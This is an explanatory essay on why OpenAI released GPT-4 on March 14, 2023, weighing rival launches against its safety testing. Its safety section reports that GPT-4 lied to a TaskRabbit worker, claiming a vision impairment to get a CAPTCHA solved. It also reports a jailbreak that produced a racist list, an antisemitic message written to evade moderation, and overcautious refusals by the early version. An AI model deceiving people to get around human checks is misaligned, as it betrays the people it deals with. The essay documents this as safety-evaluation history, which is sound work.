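# Why GPT-4 launched on March 14, 2023: rival releases, safety testing and the choice of date

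## What was released around March 14, 2023, and who were the rivals?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that generates text after being trained on a very large amount of text written by people. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released it on Tuesday, March 14, 2023. On the same day, a smaller company, Anthropic, introduced an AI assistant called Claude, and Google announced the PaLM API, a service that let outside programmers use Google's language models. A week later, Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public.

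OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it publicly for about seven months. Possible explanations for the release date include fear of rivals, the safety work OpenAI did in the meantime, and the plans of Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, which was using GPT-4 before the public launch. How much weight each deserves depends partly on who the companies were and what they released that week.

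A company can release a language model as a chatbot, a program that holds a typed conversation with its user. It can also offer an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get an answer back. The company can limit the number of users of either one with a waitlist, a queue of people waiting for the company to give them access.

### The companies

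OpenAI became widely known through ChatGPT, a chatbot it released on November 30, 2022. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. It had 100 million monthly active users within two months, according to *AI Spring?* (2023), in which Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reviewed the March releases. No consumer application had grown so fast before.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and computers. The two companies struck a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, as Guzman reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023). Microsoft had begun to build OpenAI's technology into its own products, including Bing Chat, a search chatbot it launched in February. On March 14, Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on GPT-4.

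Google, owned by Alphabet, had worked on language models for years but had mostly kept them inside its own products or in limited trials. *PaLM API & MakerSuite* (Huffman and Woodward, 2023) mentioned one model used in Google Search and another, LaMDA, that people could try in an experimental app. Guzman wrote that Google had stepped up its AI work because OpenAI and Microsoft now threatened its business. Google announced Bard on February 6.

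Anthropic's co-founders included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both former OpenAI executives, as Rappler noted in *Alphabet-backed Anthropic releases OpenAI competitor Claude*, and the company focused on making models less likely to produce offensive or dangerous text. The trade publication Voicebot, in *Anthropic Unveils Generative AI Chatbot Claude* (2023), said Anthropic was founded in 2021 and took the founders' history as a sign that it wanted to compete directly with OpenAI. Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 as rival Anthropic rolls out new Claude chatbot* (2023). Google and Anthropic, the two companies that made announcements alongside OpenAI on March 14, were therefore rivals with a financial tie.

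| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI | Finishes training GPT-4 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 |
| January 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Agree on a $10 billion partnership |
| February 6, 2023 | Google | Announces Bard |
| February 2023 | Microsoft | Launches Bing Chat |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-4 |
| March 14, 2023 | Anthropic | Introduces Claude |
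| March 14, 2023 | Google | Announces the PaLM API and new AI features for its office software |
| March 16, 2023 | Microsoft | Announces AI features for its Office programs |
| March 21, 2023 | Google | Opens Bard to the public |

People outside OpenAI knew roughly when GPT-4 was coming. The week before the launch, Microsoft Germany's chief technology officer said it would appear in the week of March 14, according to gHacks in *The future of AI is now* (2023).

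The week also had more releases than the table shows. Stanford HAI listed Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, and ChatGLM, a Chinese-English chat model from Tsinghua University. EMARKETER, in *Google launches a PaLM API and injects AI chatbot tech into Workspace*, added an AI tutor from the language-learning company Duolingo and paid access to Poe, a chatbot app from the question-and-answer site Quora. The Duolingo and Quora products launched alongside GPT-4 because they ran on it and their makers had to wait for OpenAI. The timing of Claude and the PaLM API is harder to explain, since neither depended on GPT-4 in that way.

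### Who could use each release on the day

All three March 14 announcements tend to go down in timelines as "releases". They gave very different numbers of people something to use.

GPT-4 was the most accessible of them. OpenAI said in its launch post, which the weblog entry *GPT-4* (2023) reproduced the next day, that it was releasing text input through ChatGPT and through an API with a waitlist. ChatGPT access required ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription. Subscribers had a usage cap, which OpenAI said it might adjust, as Search Engine Land reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded*. OpenAI invited some developers from the API waitlist on launch day and planned to admit others gradually, to keep demand in line with its capacity. GPT-4 could also take images as input, but OpenAI held that feature back and was preparing it with a single partner.

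Some businesses had been working with GPT-4 before the announcement. Stanford HAI named Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy, Duolingo and Stripe among the organizations with offerings built on it. ChatGPT subscribers could try the model immediately, while developers had to join a waitlist. The free version of ChatGPT did not include GPT-4, but its users could access the model through Bing Chat.

GPT-4 got most of the day's attention partly because it was noticeably better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

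Anthropic's offer was narrower. In its March 14 post, *Introducing Claude* (2023), the company said it had spent several months in closed testing with partners including Notion, Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and was ready to offer Claude "more broadly". It offered two versions, Claude and the faster, cheaper Claude Instant, and anyone else who wanted either had to request access. HITB, reposting an Ars Technica report, described the users as a limited early-access group plus Anthropic's commercial partners, and Stanford HAI called the release invite-only. Claude's chat window was inside Anthropic's console for developers, so SiliconANGLE overstated its availability when it wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their models to consumers through a chatbot interface. An ordinary person could more realistically talk to Claude through a partner's product, such as Quora's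 Poe.

Outsiders had used Claude before March 14. TechCrunch had covered it in January, when testers could reach it through the workplace chat program Slack, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Improves On ChatGPT But Still Suffers From Limitations*. In March TechCrunch dated the closed beta to late 2022 and reported that Anthropic had yet to detail its prices, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. An Anthropic spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had spent several months investing in the infrastructure for serving its models. On March 14 Anthropic gave more people access to Claude and began advertising it.

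Google's announcement gave the public nothing to use that day. Kurian (2023), who ran Google's cloud business, wrote in *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace* that "select developers" could enter a private preview of the PaLM API and MakerSuite, a tool for trying out prompts and building prototypes. The waitlist had not opened, but Google said it would soon. The preview offered an "efficient" model, with other sizes to follow. Google gave new AI tools on its cloud platform to what it calls trusted testers.

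The same post introduced writing features for Gmail and Google Docs, which would draft text on a topic the user typed in. Google planned to give these to a limited set of testers "in the coming weeks", so they were not yet available on March 14. Google's *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* records that the PaLM API stayed in private preview until Google moved it to a newer model, PaLM 2.

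A company can bring forward a blog post about a private preview on short notice much more easily than a release to every paying subscriber, which requires computing capacity, customer support and a decision that the model is fit for the public. If one of the three announcements was a quick reaction to another, Google's was the easiest to produce that way, though this does not show that Google reacted to anything.

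### The order of announcements

If one company was responding to another's announcement that day, its own had to come second. The companies' posts don't show who announced first, because Anthropic's and Kurian's both give the date but not the time.

The Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, captured OpenAI's product page *GPT-4* (2023) at 16:57 Universal Time (12:57 p.m. in New York and 9:57 a.m. in San Francisco). The page was therefore online by then, and perhaps well before.

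Claude was probably released shortly before GPT-4. SiliconANGLE reported, in an article last updated at 4:17 p.m. Eastern time that day, that Anthropic introduced Claude "shortly before" OpenAI introduced GPT-4 that morning. I would be cautious with this report because it is the only direct statement about the order and gives no clock times. TechCrunch's report is consistent with it, describing Claude as available "as of this morning", but does not compare the two releases.

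Google's place in the sequence is unknown. Huffman and Woodward wrote that Google had announced the PaLM API "earlier today", so Kurian's post came before theirs, but this doesn't show whether either came before the OpenAI or Anthropic announcements. Guzman's article in Fortune, stamped 5:05 p.m. Eastern, already mentioned the new features for Google Docs and Sheets, so Google could have announced them at almost any time in the working day before then.

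The times on programmer Simon Willison's weblog can't show whether GPT-4 came out before Claude on March 14. Willison (2023) lists GPT-4 at 5:02 p.m. and Claude at 8:01 p.m., but he says in a note beneath the Claude entry that he added it on February 25, 2026, to fill a gap in his list of model releases.

### How the press described the day

Most reporters described the launch as part of a competition. Guzman called GPT-4 the "latest salvo" in a heated competition among technology companies. Reuters, in *ChatGPT maker starts release of powerful AI known as GPT-4* (2023), expected the model to bring more competition between Microsoft and Google. A longer version of the story, Gulf Times' *OpenAI releases powerful AI known as GPT-4*, described technology companies as "locked in competition" for business. TechSpot called it a race in its headline, *As the AI race unfolds, OpenAI keeps the lead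 and unveils GPT-4* (2023). Three days later, the description of a New York Times podcast episode, *GPT-4 Is Here + The Group Chat Bank Run* (2023), referred to an accelerating "A.I. arms race". EMARKETER was more specific and compared Google's news with Microsoft's office products, an area where it saw Google trying to win.

This coverage is decent evidence that observers saw the companies as competitors, which they were, but weak evidence about the choice of date. Reporters would have written about a race even if GPT-4 had come out in April, and Guzman, for one, did not report why OpenAI picked that Tuesday.

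The few writers who remarked on the shared date were much less certain. Voicebot's reporter wrote that Claude's arrival on the same day as GPT-4 "may be a coincidence", though a notable one. *PaLM API and MakerSuite*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted how few details Google had given and asked whether the company had rushed its announcement to compete with GPT-4. Even if that guess were right, it would explain Google's timing but not OpenAI's, because Google could have been rushing to respond to GPT-4 only if OpenAI had already chosen its date or was about to.

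The announcements shared a date, but that alone doesn't establish why. Companies releasing products in a busy month could have chosen the same Tuesday by chance, or one of them could have learned of another's plans and moved its own announcement.

In OpenAI's case, some of the evidence that might decide between such explanations is more direct than the rest. Some of it concerns the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which was a different product and a separate decision. Some concerns GPT-4 more generally, such as whether competition made OpenAI want to release it sooner. The scarcest evidence is about why OpenAI chose March 14 rather than, say, March 7 or April 4. A message or a participant's account linking that date to a rival's plans would answer the question directly. Even strong proof that OpenAI worried about its competitors would not explain why it chose that day.

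## How far did fear of rivals shape OpenAI's release plans?

The best evidence that OpenAI changed a release because of a rival concerns ChatGPT, which came out about fifteen weeks before GPT-4. Much of it comes from Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, who described the decision in a column on February 3, 2023. Tony (2023) reprinted the column in full in a blog post, *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

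### The November 2022 decision

In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" within two weeks. The order confused some of them, because they had spent the year working toward GPT-4. After months of testing and fine-tuning (further training that shapes how a model answers), GPT-4 was nearly ready. OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Roose attributed this plan to three people with knowledge of the company's inner workings.

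OpenAI's top executives then changed their minds, for two reasons. Some of them worried that rival companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that quickly releasing a chatbot built on an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4. ChatGPT went live thirteen days later.

Roose's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI declined to comment or to make any employees available. He attributes the fear only to "some" executives and doesn't name the rivals. But he published the column five weeks before GPT-4 came out, so the sources could not have fitted their story to the March launch.

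According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, the executives were reacting to a rumor that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. The rumor was wrong, as Anthropic was testing Claude privately but had no plans to release it soon. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book, so Hao's account, like Roose's, lacks the company's side.

An essay in The Atlantic for ChatGPT's third anniversary also mentions a single competitor. According to the extract in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some employees feared that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, went ahead anyway, hoping to get to market before a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the technology. The Atlantic published Hao's reporting on OpenAI in 2023, so the essay may repeat that account rather than confirm it.

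People who spoke under their own names put less weight on rivals. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two OpenAI researchers, described the debate over releasing ChatGPT in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Some colleagues wanted to wait for something more polished, and there was a case for building the chatbot on GPT-4 instead. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had the deciding vote. He and Altman both wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. The Verge also mentions the fear of competitors, but attributes it to the New York Times rather than to the people it interviewed.

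Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave CNBC a similar account, which OODA Loop summarized in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. The executives devoted a whole meeting to whether they should release the chatbot, a few weeks before it came out. OpenAI was short of computing capacity, and not everyone thought the chatbot was worth the time. Altman favored "just trying it".

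The two sets of accounts are compatible. Altman could have liked the idea of a public chatbot for its own sake, and the rumor could have made November seem like the time to release it. Employees interviewed at their company's headquarters also had a reason to prefer the explanation that didn't involve a rival. Fear of a rival probably did affect the timing, though the evidence still comes from a few unnamed people.

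### Why a rumor was enough to move ChatGPT

ChatGPT was easy to bring forward. It grew out of WebGPT, a project from December 2021, and about fifty friends and relatives of the team had already tried a prototype. Kim told The Verge that the team had built much of the system by the time of the decision but had not tested its security. The team spent much of the two weeks on red teaming, trying to make the model misbehave in order to find and reduce its faults.

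Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that it would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff the day before the launch to expect no more than one popular Twitter thread, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit when they launched it* (2023). The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2023), reported that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that the team would not have wanted to ship it just before a holiday week if they had had more warning of its success.

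OpenAI's board seems to have had little part in the decision to release ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing it without communicating with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because the trial was over a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who fell out with the company, and she works for one of his companies and has four children with him. But her testimony fits what employees said about how casually OpenAI treated the release.

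Executives thought they had little to lose by releasing ChatGPT, so a fairly weak fear of rivals could change its date. GPT-4 was the model the company had been working toward all year. Evidence that OpenAI would rush out a side project because of a rumor doesn't show that it would also rush GPT-4.

Altman had been thinking about rivals' timing before the Anthropic rumor. On October 1, 2022, he emailed the board about releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers and that was roughly as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduced part of it. Altman wanted to release the model soon, "before Stability or someone else does", meaning Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for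 new projects to raise money.

This is better evidence of motive than the anonymous accounts, because Altman wrote it at the time and for colleagues. It also shows that motive is limited evidence about release dates, since OpenAI released no such model in the months before GPT-4 even though Altman had wanted to release one first.

### Did the scare change GPT-4's date?

OpenAI had meant to release GPT-4 and a chatbot together. The November decision brought the chatbot forward, but neither Roose nor Hao reports that it changed the schedule for GPT-4. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 since before the scare, and March 14 fits that plan, though toward the late end. In February, Roose wrote only that GPT-4 was "still scheduled to come out this year", which is too vague to show whether the plan had changed.

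Some evidence suggests that talk of a release began even earlier. A draft book chapter from 2023, filed as an exhibit in the Musk case, describes a dinner at Bill Gates's home on August 24, 2022, where Altman demonstrated GPT-4. The chapter, quoted in *Highlights musk v altman openai*, says he showed "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". I give this little weight as evidence of a schedule, because the name ChatGPT did not exist that August and so the wording must be hindsight.

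The executives' choice of model in November is more informative. If they feared a rival's chatbot, their strongest response would have been to release GPT-4, which was much better than GPT-3.5 and, by Roose's account, nearly ready. They released the older model instead, while safety work on GPT-4 continued. So in the period when fear of a rival is best documented, OpenAI responded without hurrying GPT-4. Pressure could still have affected GPT-4 later, and ChatGPT's success could plausibly have changed that pressure in two ways.

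On one reading, ChatGPT eased OpenAI's fear of rivals. Once OpenAI had the most popular chatbot in the world, no rival could beat it to that position, so the company could take longer over GPT-4. The extra time was also useful. *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023) reported that some of the feedback used to refine GPT-4 came from ChatGPT's users, according to Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on making models do what people want. This fulfilled the second motive in Roose's account.

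Altman's public behavior that winter fits this reading. In December, he asked Brockman to delete a tweet saying ChatGPT had reached two million users, because it seemed unwise to advertise such fast growth. In January, according to Kahn, Altman called the rumors about GPT-4 "ridiculous" and said people were "begging to be disappointed". *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a LessWrong post, discusses his remark that OpenAI's products come out when "society is ready". The poster doubted that competition would let OpenAI keep to that for long. None of this is strong evidence, since a chief executive in a hurry could have said the same things.

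On the other reading, ChatGPT raised the pressure by provoking much larger companies. In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a slate of AI products immediately. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Google's top lawyer had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to drop their usual caution. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* also links Google's alarm over ChatGPT to its rush to release Bard. Roose noted that the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March.

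In November, OpenAI's executives had reacted to a false rumor about one small company, but by early February they could see that Google and Baidu were about to release chatbots. ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", according to *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, an article on the site of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. In an interview on the podcast *On with Kara Swisher*, Altman doubted that Google or anyone else would be offering its most advanced AI to the public if OpenAI had not started doing so years earlier.

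The evidence that ChatGPT made Google hurry is much stronger than the evidence that Google then made OpenAI hurry. Google's response gave OpenAI a reason to release GPT-4 sooner, but the accounts of that response don't describe OpenAI acting on it. The release date doesn't settle the question either, because "early 2023" is a wide window. GPT-4 could have come out two weeks ahead of an internal target, or six weeks behind one, and still have matched the plan Roose described. Some pressures may also have sped up the release while others delayed it, roughly canceling out.

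### Competition as a reason for secrecy

OpenAI's leaders spoke openly about competition in the week of the launch, but mostly to explain why they were keeping GPT-4's design secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with the model, does not give its size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, or how OpenAI assembled the training data. It cites "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as reasons. OpenAI said it planned to share more with some outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

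Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said competition was a bigger reason than safety. "It's competitive out there," he told James Vincent of The Verge for *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. Kahn got much the same answer, that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly.

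Altman put less emphasis on competition. When Swisher suggested to him that the secrecy was just about competition, he said it clearly was not, though he admitted that OpenAI wanted to be successful. This doesn't contradict Sutskever, who had also given safety as a reason but ranked it below competition. Sutskever's ranking is more believable because it was less flattering to OpenAI.

Sutskever was talking about being copied in these remarks, so they aren't evidence about the launch date. Fear of being copied gives a company some reason to wait, because rivals can study a model's answers once it is public, whereas fear of a rival getting there first is a reason to release early. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers … won't put on safety limits*, took the comments as an acknowledgment that rivals were close behind OpenAI, which seems right.

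Asked about the release itself, Sutskever gave a different reason. He told Kahn it was "appropriate to proceed" because OpenAI had judged its safeguards effective enough, GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on measures such as how often it made things up, and the company was monitoring users. His answer explains why OpenAI thought it could release GPT-4, but not why it did so that week.

Altman talked about rivals mainly as a danger to the public. In an interview recorded the day after the launch, he said that other developers would not adopt some of OpenAI's safety limits and that society had limited time to work out how to respond. He also argued for releasing models in steps, telling ABC News that the downside would be much greater if OpenAI worked in secret and then released something like a "GPT-7" all at once (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks*,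 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said ChatGPT was open to the public mainly because OpenAI was "gathering a lot of feedback". Feedback is also the second motive in Roose's account.

These are arguments for releasing models early and often. They would have supported a launch in February or April just as well.

### Was GPT-4 itself hurried or held back?

No OpenAI leader is known to have said publicly that the company hurried GPT-4 to beat a rival, or chose March 14 because of one. Nothing like that has surfaced from Hao's book or from Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman based on more than two hundred interviews.

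The lack of reports of a rush to release GPT-4 is modest evidence that there wasn't one. Several people, some anonymous and some named, have described the scramble to release ChatGPT, and a comparable scramble before March would have involved many of the same people. But reporters had more reason to ask about ChatGPT because it was a surprise hit, so a smaller change to GPT-4's schedule could easily have gone unreported.

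Altman told Swisher on March 21, the day Google opened Bard to the public, that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back. He said it had become something of an open secret in Silicon Valley that OpenAI had had GPT-4 "done for a long time", and that many people had urged the company to release the model and accused it of keeping GPT-4 from society. He said OpenAI had wanted to take the time to get it right.

Altman had a reason to tell it this way. Swisher had just asked about a profit-driven arms race, and Altman went on to criticize the "shortcuts" that other companies seemed to want to take. He also played down the competition, claiming to pay only "some attention" to products like Claude and Bard and to worry more about someone with a completely different approach. Swisher did not quite believe this, and the October email about Stability is also a good reason to doubt it.

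The claim that GPT-4 had been finished for a long time is easier to accept, because OpenAI completed the model's training in August 2022. Altman did not explain how OpenAI decided in March that it had got the model right.

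## Did safety work decide when GPT-4 was ready?

A good deal of documentation supports Altman's claim that OpenAI held GPT-4 back to get it right. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published with the model, describes GPT-4's risks, the tests OpenAI ran and the safeguards it added. According to the card, the company had been working on the model and its release plan since early August 2022.

A company can spend seven months on safety and still pick its launch day for another reason. Safety set the date only if OpenAI had a condition that GPT-4 needed to meet before release, GPT-4 met it shortly before March 14, and OpenAI launched because of that. The months of safety work show only that OpenAI did not release GPT-4 as soon as it could.

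### What OpenAI did after August 2022

The GPT-4 that people used in March differed from the one that finished training in August, because OpenAI fine-tuned the model for months in between. The training that ended in August was therefore almost certainly pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning in which a GPT model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The system card compares two fine-tuned versions: GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, and GPT-4-launch, which OpenAI released.

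OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for its red team in August. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to fix. They also tested versions with some of the fixes, but not the finished model. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

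For 50 people, that comes to 500 to 2,000 hours, or at most about a year's work for one full-time employee. If everyone had tested at once, the red teaming would have fit into a few weeks. It presumably took months because OpenAI worked in rounds and retrained the model between them.

Testers researched chemical, nuclear and other unconventional weapons faster with GPT-4 than with search engines, in some cases by several hours, although many of its answers were too vague to use. One tester connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and used it to find a purchasable alternative to a leukemia drug. The drug was harmless, but OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. OpenAI used the testers' data and recommendations to train GPT-4, for example to get better at refusing requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals.

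The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In ARC's preliminary tests it could not, though it completed some of the smaller tasks involved. In one, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

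ARC never had access to the final version of GPT-4, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. Both improvements were relevant to the abilities ARC was testing. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and fine-tune it for the task, before anyone could reliably judge this risk. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests.

To train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI had human trainers write sample answers for it to imitate and rank its own answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It then adjusted GPT-4 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made GPT-4 much safer but left it unreliable. The early version was also too cautious at times. In one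 example from the technical report, it refused to suggest where to find cheap cigarettes.

OpenAI tried to correct both problems by using GPT-4 as a grader. The grader received a written set of rules and one of GPT-4's answers, usually with the request that had prompted it. It sorted the answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, a rambling refusal or an answer containing banned content. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. To teach GPT-4 to tell the two apart, OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into very similar harmless ones. It paid people to try to get around the safeguards so that it could train on their attempts.

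Another part of the safety work was meant to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, and for this OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. ChatGPT came out on November 30, so OpenAI can't have done this part before December. The safety work therefore continued into the winter.

Some safeguards were outside the model. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, flagged possible violations of OpenAI's rules, and human reviewers checked how well the classifiers worked. OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking the rules. It built new classifiers faster by using GPT-4 to help define content categories and label examples. OpenAI presented this monitoring as a way to deal with faults that remained after training, so it evidently did not expect to remove them all before release.

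### How much safer GPT-4 became

OpenAI published examples of the early and launch versions of GPT-4 answering the same requests. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version suggested methods and the launch version declined. The early version also named websites selling unlicensed guns, which the launch version refused to do. OpenAI chose these examples by hand and warned that they don't show how often such answers occurred.

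In other examples, the launch version still complied with harmful requests. It wrote an antisemitic message intended to avoid removal by Twitter, and a program that calculated attractiveness from race and gender, though it added a warning to the program. OpenAI also showed a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, in which a user told GPT-4 to do the opposite of what it normally would and got a racist list.

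OpenAI also published measurements from tests including RealToxicityPrompts and TruthfulQA. RealToxicityPrompts uses 100,000 sentence fragments from the web to check whether a model will produce toxic text. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can pick a true statement over false ones that sound plausible.

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 at launch | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less often | GPT-3.5 |
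| Handling sensitive requests, such as for medical advice, as OpenAI's policies require | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic answers on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.73%, against 6.48% | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding made-up additions to a text supplied by the user | 29 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | About 60%, against 30% | An earlier version |

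These improvements are large, but nearly all are measured against GPT-3.5. They can't show how much OpenAI's work after August improved GPT-4, because GPT-4 was a more capable model to begin with. The TruthfulQA result comes closest to showing this. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before RLHF and much better afterward, so the fine-tuning clearly helped. However, the test measures truthfulness, not whether the model will help someone do harm.

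OpenAI did not date the scores either. GPT-4 might have reached the 82% reduction in January, or a few days before launch. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) reported in June that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for disallowed content, but it also did not say when GPT-4 reached that rate. Dated scores might show that GPT-4 became safe enough in early March, which would be evidence that safety set the launch date.

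OpenAI also acknowledged gaps in the measurements. It had designed and tested most of the safeguards in English and from an American point of view, and had not tested them thoroughly in other languages.

### Six months or eight?

OpenAI has given different figures for how long the safety work took. Its launch post, *GPT-4*, reported "6 months iteratively aligning" the model. Willison (2023) copied that sentence on launch day in *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*, so the figure was in the post from the start. But early readers of the system card quoted a sentence in which OpenAI claimed to have spent eight months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". In later copies of the card, the same sentence has "six" instead.

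OpenAI probably corrected the card after releasing it. The LessWrong post *GPT-4* pointed out that OpenAI had published the card twice, as a separate 60-page file and inside the 98-page technical report. Later copies of both give the figure as six months and include a footnote saying that some safety work began even earlier, such as tests on versions of GPT-4 saved during training. The passage that early readers quoted lacks this footnote, and its next footnote is number 25 instead of 26, as one would expect if OpenAI added the note when it changed the figure. The change must have come quickly, because *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), an article from the same month, already quoted the six-month version.

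Neither figure is exact. March 14 was 225 days after August 1 and 195 days after August 31, so GPT-4 launched about six and a half to seven and a half months after training ended. OpenAI's statement that it had been at work since early August suggests the longer end of that range. Counting every calendar month from August to March, including the incomplete ones, gives eight. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) and Altman's testimony later used "more than 6 months", which is true on any count.

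The discrepancy matters little, because eight months of safety work would be no better evidence than six that safety determined the launch date. What OpenAI did in those months matters more, because not all of it was safety work in the ordinary sense.

According to Kahn, OpenAI spent about six months after pre-training making GPT-4 both safer and easier to use. In the week of the launch, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that making GPT-4 safer looked very similar to the other work of making a model useful and powerful, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. He also said that RLHF was perhaps not even mostly a safety technique.

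A forum post, *"GPT-4's release was delayed by ~8 months because they wanted to do safety testing"*, questions whether safety work delayed GPT-4 at all, given this overlap. Perhaps OpenAI needed the months after August to make the model useful, and did the red teaming alongside that work without losing much time.

Safety work probably did delay GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. OpenAI was already letting customers try a fine-tuned GPT-4 in August 2022, and at least one of them found it astonishingly good, so the company did not need seven more months to make the model usable. It may have needed some of that time to make a better product or to obtain enough computers to run it. Even on launch day, OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained".

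### Racing as a reason to wait

Competition also gave OpenAI a reason to delay GPT-4. The company worried that a launch would encourage other developers to race, lowering safety standards. OpenAI wrote that this was one reason it had spent six months on safety before launching. It recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the launch would affect the risk of a race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce that risk.

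OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra six-month delay that forecasters had predicted would help slow the race, so slowing the race was not its overriding priority. That doesn't mean it was hurrying to beat a rival or thought GPT-4 was unsafe. OpenAI could have accepted the forecast and still decided that the benefit didn't justify waiting. It also called its forecasting method experimental. OpenAI explained its doubts about a quiet launch, which recent releases had shown to have limited effect, but gave no reason for rejecting the delay.

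### What one tester saw

The most detailed inside account of the red teaming is Nathan Labenz's essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer, and OpenAI emailed him access to GPT-4 in August 2022 as part of a customer preview. He was so impressed that he asked whether there was a safety review he could join. He then tested the model for two months and, by his own count, spent 80 hours a week on it, more in one week than the Financial Times's experts spent in total.

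Labenz was unimpressed by the project. He counted about 30 participants, fewer than OpenAI's figure of 50, perhaps because more experts joined after he left. Only half of those he counted were engaged, and most had little skill in writing prompts. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. It told the testers nothing about its launch plans except that it would not release the model right away and that this was not the final version.

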